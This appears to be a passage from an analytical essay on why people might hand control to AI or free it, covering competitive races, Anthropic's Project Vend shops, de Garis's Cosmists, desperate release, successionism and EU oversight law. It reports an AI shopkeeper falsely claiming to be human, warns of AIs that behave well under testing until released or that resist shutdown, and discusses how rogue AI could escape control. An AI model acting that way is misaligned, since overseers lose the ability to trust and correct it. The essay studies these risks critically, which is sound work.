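Sotala thought an AI could run a business better than people because it would think faster, handle more information and have no office politics. He recognized that a malfunction could ruin the firm, which would make large, established companies cautious. Sotala argued that start-ups would therefore go first, since they have less to lose and need some way to beat the established firms. (He cited Knight Capital as evidence that some firms will take such risks.)

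A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose software can replace a firm's managers and save £100,000 a year, but has a 2% chance each year of making a mistake that causes £10 million of damage. The expected damage is £200,000 a year, twice the saving. An established firm that could pay the whole £10 million should keep its managers. A start-up with £50,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only £1,000 a year, and it will use the software. If the mistake happens, the victims bear the other £9.95 million.

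Sotala suggested that someone could set up many AI-run companies with a little money each and profit from the few that succeeded. If such companies began to take customers from established firms, those firms would have to give AI more control too. He called this a "race to the bottom of human control", by analogy with countries that cut taxes to attract business, and expected it only if regulation was too weak to prevent it.

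Start-ups may not keep their lead for long, because an established firm can limit its losses in the same way by putting an AI-run business into a small subsidiary. That would speed up the race. But the established firm would also risk its reputation, which limited liability doesn't protect.

### A model of a race

Sotala compared this contest to a mathematical model by three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

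- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

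The number *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, the teams' abilities usually differ so much that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose two teams compete, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its AI works 90% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting.

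The teams stop cutting when both reach 0.5. A team that cuts further, to 0.4, gets 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238. A team that goes back up to 0.6 wins only 40.5% of the time and gets 0.243. Both are worse than the 0.25 each team gets by staying at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team gets half the payoff it would have had if neither had cut anything.

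The general rule for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability comes from the same trade-off. Lowering *s* by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

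If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With five teams instead of two, *s* falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams that are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), *s* is 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. These results give some support to proposals to merge projects or build trust between them.

More surprisingly, the danger can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, now with µ set to 2, the chance of disaster is 0% if they know nothing about capabilities. If each knows only its own capability, the chance is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions, though. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding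 teams can reduce the danger, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the gloomy conclusion in an unpublished paper, *AI races*. He argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they have better options, such as choosing at random who drops out. In the example with two teams, if they tossed a coin and the winner proceeded with complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets from racing. However, the loser would have to keep its promise to stop, and someone would have to enforce it. Competition law would usually forbid such a deal between ordinary companies.

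### What changes when firms use AI instead of building it

To apply the model to Sotala's race, let *s* stand for how much human control a firm keeps. Some of the model's assumptions make the race look worse than it would be, and others make it look better.

The model has one winner, but in most markets a slower firm survives with fewer customers, so a rival's success hurts it less. The value of *e* is close to 0 for two bakeries in different towns and may be closer to 1 for two airlines flying the same route. Skill also matters more in some trades than others. A large µ describes a trade like law, where a firm whose clients pay for good judgment gains little by being slightly cheaper.

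The teams in the model also choose only once, whereas firms can learn from each other's failures. A firm that sees a rival's AI lose a lot of money can put its managers back in charge before it suffers the same loss.

On the other hand, the risk of disaster in the model comes only from the winning team, but any firm that uses AI can cause an accident. If 100 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of these accidents would be much smaller than the disaster in the model, though.

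The biggest difference is who suffers when things go wrong. In the model, a reckless team loses everything in a disaster, and fear of this stops the two teams at 0.5 instead of 0. The start-up with £50,000 has much less to lose, so it could give up more control than the model predicts. But if an AI's mistakes hurt only the firm that uses it, and drive its customers to more careful rivals, the firm has more reason for caution than the teams do.

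Finally, more human control doesn't always reduce risk, as more safety does in the model. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automatic check caught far more of them than people did. A firm that can replace human checks with a better automatic one can both work faster and reduce its risk, so competition doesn't push it to trade safety for speed.

### Shops run by AI

The argument also assumes that a firm makes more money without people. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested this on a very small scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices.

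Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the AI's instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The AI could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office's messaging system, while people did the physical work.

Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling items far below cost, especially tungsten cubes, and it missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

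In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to three locations, according to *Project Vend 2*. A second agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, did well, partly because its job was clearly separate.

Anthropic had also given Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused, so it was not much stricter than Claudius. Both also supported a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

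The Wall Street Journal hosted another version in its newsroom that autumn. Reporters persuaded the software to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. When the AI chief executive tried to restore order, one reporter produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's powers. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

These customers were trying to trick the AI for fun, which most shoppers wouldn't bother to do, but fraudsters would try to trick it for more than a free games console. The models are also out of date, and performance improved a lot within a single year, so the losses are poor evidence of what an AI could manage in December 2026. The experiments are better evidence of what supervision such a business needs. A second AI of the same kind did little to correct the flaw it shared with the first, and a person caught the illegal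 contract.

None of these shops was the kind of company Bayern described. Anthropic could change the software or close the business at any time, and it could afford to lose the small sums involved. Profits from a few refrigerators also don't show that an AI is cheaper than a shopkeeper, since an ordinary firm would have to pay for the model and for engineers to fix its mistakes.

### How much firms have delegated

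Larger firms have mostly given agents particular jobs. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organization was scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any single function, such as marketing or finance. The survey is more than a year old, and using an agent doesn't necessarily mean letting it act without approval. Programming has gone further in letting agents do that, as Claude Code's automatic mode shows.

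This looks more like Sotala's gradual upgrades than his start-ups that hand over the whole company. It also fits Drexler's expectation that AI would take over separate services while people kept making the strategic decisions. Both writers could be right for now, because Sotala's process also starts with separate services, but they disagree about whether it stops there.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed a well-known shift to AI customer service. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, though the assistant still handled most enquiries. Competition therefore gave Klarna a reason to cut costs and, when customers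 complained, a reason to restore some of the human service it had cut.

### Whether customers and insurers can reward caution

Klarna's customers could tell that the service had got worse, but customers would find it much harder to notice that a firm had stopped checking its AI for rare, serious errors. A firm that keeps human reviewers pays them every day, though they may catch a serious error only once in ten years. Customers who can't see the difference will tend to buy from the cheaper firm, so the careful firm will lose business until its rival has an accident.

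An insurer can do better, because it can inspect a firm before covering it and compare losses across many clients. With the 2% risk in the example, an insurer covering the full £10 million would have to charge at least £200,000 a year. The software saves only £100,000, so even the start-up would be better off with human managers. If the software improved until the risk was 0.5%, the premium could fall to around £50,000, and both firms could reasonably use it. With insurance, how much control people gave up would depend on how reliable the AI was, whatever competitors were doing.

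This works only if the law requires the start-up to buy the insurance, because otherwise it would have a strong incentive not to. Liability law has the same weakness against a firm with nothing to lose. A government could impose the requirement on every company that does business in its territory, wherever the company is registered. LoPucki noted that governments generally have the power to set such conditions for foreign companies but rarely use it.

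In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including the American company WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. They found the risk hard to price, partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. An exclusion makes a well-funded firm more careful, because it would have to pay for its AI's mistakes itself, but the start-up with £50,000 would carry on as before.

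## De Garis's "Cosmists" and others who would free an AI on principle or in desperation

Sotala wrote that people might release an AI voluntarily because they believe humanity ought to build its own successor, or because they will die within months unless a machine finds a cure. Compulsory insurance might restrain an owner who frees software for profit, but not these people. Competition does not motivate them, so reducing competitive pressure would not change their reasons either.

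### The Cosmists and the Terrans

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, and that the split would end in a war with billions of dead. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his name for a machine vastly more intelligent than any person. The paper dates from 2008, when he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks. The paper's idea goes back to *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in 1989.

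In the 2008 paper, De Garis quantified "vastly" by comparing processing rates. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry at most 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He calculated that a handheld computer storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. These figures measure only raw speed, and De Garis admitted that the supercomputers of 2008 were still far from intelligent even though they came close to the brain's rate.

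The Cosmists want to build artilects anyway. They think that humans, who live about 80 years in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, should create something able to explore and understand the rest of it. Most of them aren't religious, but the project gives them the awe that others find in religion, and they feel they are building gods. They also think curiosity is so deep in human nature that somebody will build artilects regardless. De Garis added economic and military momentum, which are both forms of competitive pressure. The dispute is about whether to build the machines, but a Cosmist would not want to confine one either, because a confined artilect couldn't explore the galaxy.

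The Cosmists' opponents are the Terrans, who fear that artilects would come to see people as pests. De Garis expected the Terrans to conclude that they must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards it would be too late to fight them, and kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. A third group, the Cyborgs, would add artificial parts to their own brains, but the Terrans would treat them as enemies too. De Garis told Vice, in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, that a baby with a grain of sand's worth of such circuitry in its brain would no longer be human.

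The death toll comes from extending a graph of major wars. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million, so the paper projects that a war late in this century would kill billions. Three hand-picked wars are a weak basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has continued the curve. The historical figures are also imprecise. The paper gives about 300 million political deaths in the 20th century, but another de Garis essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, gives 200 million.

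The first-strike reasoning deserves more attention, but it holds only if the Terrans have no peaceful way to stop the Cosmists. The most prominent opponents of superintelligence today, Yudkowsky and Soares, want governments to agree on a global ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, and warns that campaigning for a pause could turn some people violent. Attacks by a few extremists are a realistic worry, but nothing so far suggests a world war between two ideologies.

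De Garis, who was torn himself, used to end talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. Usually between 40% and 60% voted in favour. Raising a hand in a lecture hall doesn't commit anyone to anything, and people who attend such talks aren't typical, but it seems that many people can at least imagine taking the Cosmists' side.

### Machines as children

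Hans Moravec, the roboticist who expected automated industries to outcompete people, found the same prospect much less upsetting. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He thought that people, like parents who expect their children to outlive them, should give the machines every advantage and bow out once humans had nothing left to contribute.

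Moravec was in no hurry to free them, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also recommended laws requiring AIs to be programmed to stay safe and subservient to human wishes. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that Moravec's version also differs from de Garis's war in that the AIs move into space and leave Earth alone, at least for a while.

The comparison with children assumes that the machines would inherit something worth passing on. Sotala and Yampolskiy object, citing Bostrom, that very intelligent machines might not be conscious and might have no interest in humour, friendship, music or anything else that people value for its own sake. An AI gets only what its makers manage to put in, without the biology and upbringing that give a human child much of this. The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that human extinction wouldn't matter if machines carried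 on only humanity's good side. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that people should be able to preserve what is good about humanity without anybody dying.

A designer might also free an AI for its own sake. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention this motive in a single sentence, about designers who would prefer advanced minds to have more freedom. The argument would be roughly that an advanced mind has interests of its own, and that locking it up is wrong unless it has done something to deserve it, which the AI has not.

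Quarantine is a good counterexample, because a government may confine a traveller with a deadly infection to protect other people even though she has done nothing wrong either. It also isn't obvious that an AI would want to be free, since its wants depend on how people made it. A designer who believes that confining an AI would wrong it can also choose not to build it.

People can become convinced on very weak evidence that an AI has interests. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, decided after long conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA that it was sentient. He published some of the conversations and introduced the chatbot to a lawyer, and Google fired him. Lemoine didn't try to release LaMDA, and it would have been harmless if he had, but he was an insider who became convinced by talking to a system far weaker than today's.

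### Freeing an AI to save lives

Someone who cares only about humans can also want an AI released early. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligent AI could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help governments avoid wars, an altruist who thinks it is ready will blame many of those deaths on the delay in releasing it.

Bostrom has turned this into a calculation. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If an AI cured ageing, everyone's yearly risk of death might fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Suppose that launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once. It raises life expectancy if

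(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the AI could only extend the remaining 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well, and another year of work would raise that to 82%. In Bostrom's model, the average person has a one-in-40 chance of dying during that year. Her chance of living to see a good outcome is then 0.975 × 82%, or almost exactly 80%, so on this measure she gains nothing by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly survive the year and would gain by waiting. A patient with a 50% chance of dying within the year has an 80% chance of a good outcome if the AI is launched today, but only 41% if the launch is delayed.

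Bostrom accepts that, other things equal, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. But he doesn't recommend immediate release. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

He also counts only people who are alive now. An altruist who includes future generations will be much more patient, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if their lives count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to reduce that risk.

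Somebody who frees a dangerous AI also takes a risk on everyone's behalf without their consent. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, but that patient chooses the risk for himself. The analogy in *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* is a stranger who drugs a short-sighted man in an alley and corrects his eyesight with a laser. The man would have good reason to be angry even if he woke up with perfect vision.

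### The dying patient and the losing side

The economist James Miller described a more selfish motive in *Singularity Rising* (2012). According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, a person close to death might release a potentially dangerous AGI because even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a woman controls a confined AI and has a 5% chance of surviving the year. If she frees it, there is a 30% chance that it finds treatments that save her and a 10% chance that it kills everybody. In the remaining 60% of cases it affects nobody's health, so her chance stays at 5%. Freeing it would raise her overall chance of survival to 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 33%. Her neighbour is healthy and has a 99% chance of surviving the year if the AI stays confined.

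| | Chance of surviving the year with the AI confined | With the AI freed |
|---|---|---|
| Dying owner | 5% | 33% |
| Healthy neighbour | 99% | 89% |

Releasing the AI raises the owner's chance of survival by 28 percentage points, but it exposes all 8 billion people alive to a 10% risk of death, or 800 million expected deaths. Even if the treatments helped 10 million other patients as much as they helped her, they would save only about 2.8 million lives on average. If she cares mainly about her own survival, releasing the AI is rational for her, though terrible for everyone else, and threatening her with prison would do little to deter her.

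Miller later found himself in a milder version of this position. *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* describes his stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels too deep in the brain for safe surgery. Doctors put the risk of another stroke at a few per cent a year. Miller is leaning towards leaving the condition untreated, partly because AI may soon make a much safer operation possible. He still opposes rapid AI progress, which he thinks would probably kill everyone. Even if he had a 3% risk of another stroke each year and it were certain to be fatal, freeing the AI in the example would cut his chance of surviving the year from 97% to 88%.

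Few dying people own an AGI, so a government that is losing a war is the more worrying case. It may have a laboratory whose staff it can order to remove an AI's safeguards. Most citizens of a defeated country usually survive, but its leaders may face execution or prison, so the gamble may be rational for the leaders and awful for their people. That gives subordinates a reason to disobey. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure in March 1945, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order. But removing an AI's safeguards might take far fewer people than blowing up a country's bridges, which would leave fewer chances for someone to refuse.

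Miller also thought a nation losing a race to build AGI might start a nuclear war to stop the winner, even if retaliation killed most of its own population. Like de Garis's Terrans, it would strike because it expected to be helpless later.

### Makers who believe their AI is safe

All these people know they are taking a risk. Sotala's list also includes makers who release an AI because they are confident it is safe. They may believe it is too weak to do serious harm, or that its values are good.

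An AI can be dangerous without excelling at everything, so people who are confident that it is weak may be wrong. Sotala argued that a single "crucial capability", such as hacking, designing biological weapons or manipulating people, could be enough. A company might correctly find that its system is very bad at running a business but overlook how good it is at breaking into computers. Later upgrades can also make the original judgement out of date. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that a research team might run a few elementary confinement procedures and feel it had done enough.

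An AI's values are harder to check, a difficulty Miller calls the "King Lear problem". In Shakespeare's play, the king divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him best, and they turn on him once they have it and no longer depend on him. Similarly, an AI that understands what its testers want to see can behave well until they release it.

Honest tests have limits too. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each safety test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. The safer system would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time and the riskier one 33% of the time. If the makers initially thought the two risks equally likely, five passes would still leave a 36% chance that they have the riskier system. Such tests quickly expose a system that is almost certain to cause disaster, but they are poor at distinguishing a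 serious risk from one half as large.

Confidence that an AI is safe is probably the hardest motive to guard against. Police can look for terrorists, and a laboratory can keep a desperate colleague away from the controls. But a confident maker means well, and would agree with any rule against releasing dangerous systems because it wouldn't seem to apply to their own. Confident makers are also usually right, since almost all released software is harmless, so regulators can't treat confidence as a warning sign. Regulators can require someone outside the company to judge whether the system is safe. Outsiders would be less biased, but an AI that fools the company's tests may fool theirs too. Regulators can also require a gradual release that the company can reverse.

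Confidence that a superintelligent AI could be controlled could even make war more likely. Miller argues that if governments had this confidence, and believed the AI would give its owner absolute dominance, it might seem rational to them to fight over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Who wants AI to take over

The best-known defender of succession by AI is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide to stop; that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and go beyond the human level; and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that people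 could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, much as Moravec had suggested, and that people should try to give AIs good values.

The claim about intelligence and power is the weakest. Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority. A superintelligent AI might differ from people, but that needs its own argument. Even if succession were certain someday, that would be no reason to release any particular system now.

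Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further and hopes for a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. He organized a symposium on the idea in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. But Faggella doesn't want just any AI to take over. The topics listed for his January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright include the traits a worthy successor should have and the kinds of succession to avoid (Wright 2026).

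*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critique from October 2025, suggests that such ideas spread because they make it less unpleasant to think that one's work might end humanity. If humans are only cruel apes, replacing them would be progress. This may explain why the view appeals to some AI developers, but a comforting belief can still be true. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, another critique, defends a milder position by imagining a wonderful new kind of forest. The reader would happily see it replace many poorer forests but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. By the same reasoning, one could welcome artificial minds and still want humanity to survive alongside them.

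### Whether one person is enough

Faggella's remark about the room supports the obvious objection that hardly anybody wants this. That objection is reassuring only if very few people could act alone.

Suppose that releasing a certain AI would be a mistake, and that each group able to release it has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. With one group, the chance of a release is 10%. With three groups that judge independently, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and with ten it is 65%. The chance rises because the most optimistic group can release the AI even if all the others decide against it. If all ten relied on the same test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure would be closer to 10%.

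Committed Cosmists are much rarer than optimists. If one in 10,000 of the people who control an AGI would free it on principle, the chance that at least one of ten people with that control would do so is 0.1%. With 100,000 people, the chance is more than 99.99%.

The number therefore depends on who can get a copy of the system, as well as on who can build it. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* describes the effort to create AGI as larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and few organizations can afford that. Copying a finished model is cheap by comparison. If its developer published it or a thief leaked it, many people would have it, and some would sooner or later strip out its safeguards. Bengio wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if we knew how to build a safe AI, it would still be unclear how to prevent other people from building dangerous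 ones.

A single release isn't necessarily fatal, though. A very large model needs expensive hardware, so most people with a copy couldn't run it at full strength. Other AIs might also help to detect and contain a rogue one. One fanatic could cause a catastrophe only if the freed system can overpower whatever governments, companies and their AIs do to stop it. That is more likely if the system is far more capable than all the others, but its developer will then probably be guarding it more closely.

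### Welfare, personhood and power

Most of what people now propose for the welfare of AIs is far more modest than setting them free. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reported that the ban covers only extreme cases, and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. The rule restricts customers and gives the models no new powers. A year earlier the company had let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That gives the models a choice, but a tiny one, because the user can start a new conversation.

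Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AIs are not conscious and can't suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026). He thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. This is a reasonable worry about training, since a model that has learned to look after itself might resist being switched off, but it is a weaker objection to a rule about how customers behave.

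Legal personhood doesn't necessarily bring autonomy. A legal person can own property and go to court, but children are legal persons and their parents still decide where they live. Pope Leo XIV opposes even legal personhood for AI. In October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). His concern about responsibility is practical as well as moral, since an owner could avoid liability through an AI with no money, much as through a start-up with few assets.

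If confinement itself made an AI suffer, its welfare would be a reason to release it. Nobody has shown that confinement does this, and there would be other remedies, such as improving the AI's conditions or designing systems that don't mind those conditions. A zoo similarly owes its tiger space, food and veterinary care, but doesn't have to release it.

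## Data protection law and driverless cars: the objection that people and institutions would keep control

Few people want to free an AI on principle, and anyone who did would still face laws, regulators and courts. Several writers of the 2010s thought that these institutions, together with ordinary caution, made it far-fetched to expect people to hand power to AI.

### The case for expecting caution

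Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made a similar argument in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He found it absurd that people in AI disaster stories are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. He argued that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it to make it safer, as with any other technology.

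A year later, Pinker wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He complained that prophets of AI disaster ignore this progress and imagine engineers one morning handing "total control of the physical world to untested machines".

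Pinker also wrote that an AI that wanted power could do nothing without human cooperation. The argument that people would release AI voluntarily starts from the same premise, but expects them to cooperate. In Sotala's version, owners hand over one job at a time and may test every upgrade. Pinker's objection is therefore strong against a sudden, reckless handover but weaker against a gradual one. The fall in accident deaths is evidence that societies learn, but they learned from accidents that most people survived.

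The economist Robin Hanson trusted law for a different reason. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live in peace with strangers who think and act differently. Hanson compared future robots to the people in a country where one might retire. A pensioner there doesn't need neighbours who share her values, as long as they respect her property. He thought people could safely lose a lot of control over AI if they and the machines lived under the same law, so he wasn't predicting that people would keep it.

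One reply, from *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, is that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. The pensioner's property is safe because the police can overpower a burglar, but it is unclear who could overpower a machine much more capable than the police.

Hanson also noticed that regulators are often stricter with machines than with people. *Hanson on Regulatory Bias* quotes his list of things that regulation seems to favour, which includes "human over machine control". If he is right, a company that replaces people with software will meet more resistance than its accident record justifies, which would delay both dangerous systems and ones that would save lives.

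Liability is the third reason to expect caution. Mind Matters (2019) predicted that a lawyer for Waymo, the driverless car company, would not persuade any jury by arguing that "the algorithm will do what the algorithm will do". A company that expects to pay damages for its software's mistakes has a reason to limit what the software may do.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

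The rule has large exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if she explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. If a bank's software rejects 1,000 applicants a week under one of these exceptions and 20 complain, the bank's staff have to review only those 20 cases, leaving 980 rejections that nobody looks at.

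Article 22 also covers only decisions about people. A wholesaler whose software orders stock, or a firm whose programs trade shares, can ignore it.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in final form in 2018, a token human review doesn't stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank therefore couldn't pay a clerk to click "confirm" on 400 rejections a day and claim that a human had made every decision. Amsterdam's court of appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

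One company can also do the calculation and leave the decision to another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

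If that were correct, OQ could not have got an explanation from anybody. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that heard her case called this a gap in legal protection and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for a ruling.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It read Article 22 as a prohibition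 in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

This legal test closely resembles a worry Friedman and Kahn raised in 1992 about the intensive-care program APACHE. Under the test, if people almost always follow a machine's recommendation, the recommendation counts as the decision, even when a person signs the form. A company can't avoid this by hiring people to approve every recommendation.

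It is unclear how much control the ruling restores. "Draws strongly" clearly covers a bank that follows the score 99 times in 100, but it may not cover one that follows it 70 times. The ruling also did not require the bank to put a person back in charge. According to Michalsons, a South African law firm, the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption permits the scoring. OQ had complained to the regulator in October 2018, so it took more than five years to establish that the rule applied to her.

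### A duty to supervise

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more direct. Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires them to be aware of automation bias. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

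This duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states accepted those dates in May 2026.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from several countries that require officials to oversee the software they use. He compared them with research on how people behave and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Like doctors and programmers, they get tired, defer to the machine or can't check its work. Worse, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt flawed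 software, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and then show with evidence that its overseers improve the decisions. The AI Act is more specific than many of the policies he studied, and nobody yet knows how well companies will comply. But telling people to be aware of automation bias doesn't remove it, and the Act's effect, like that of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, depends heavily on how a few adjectives are interpreted.

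### The crash in Tempe

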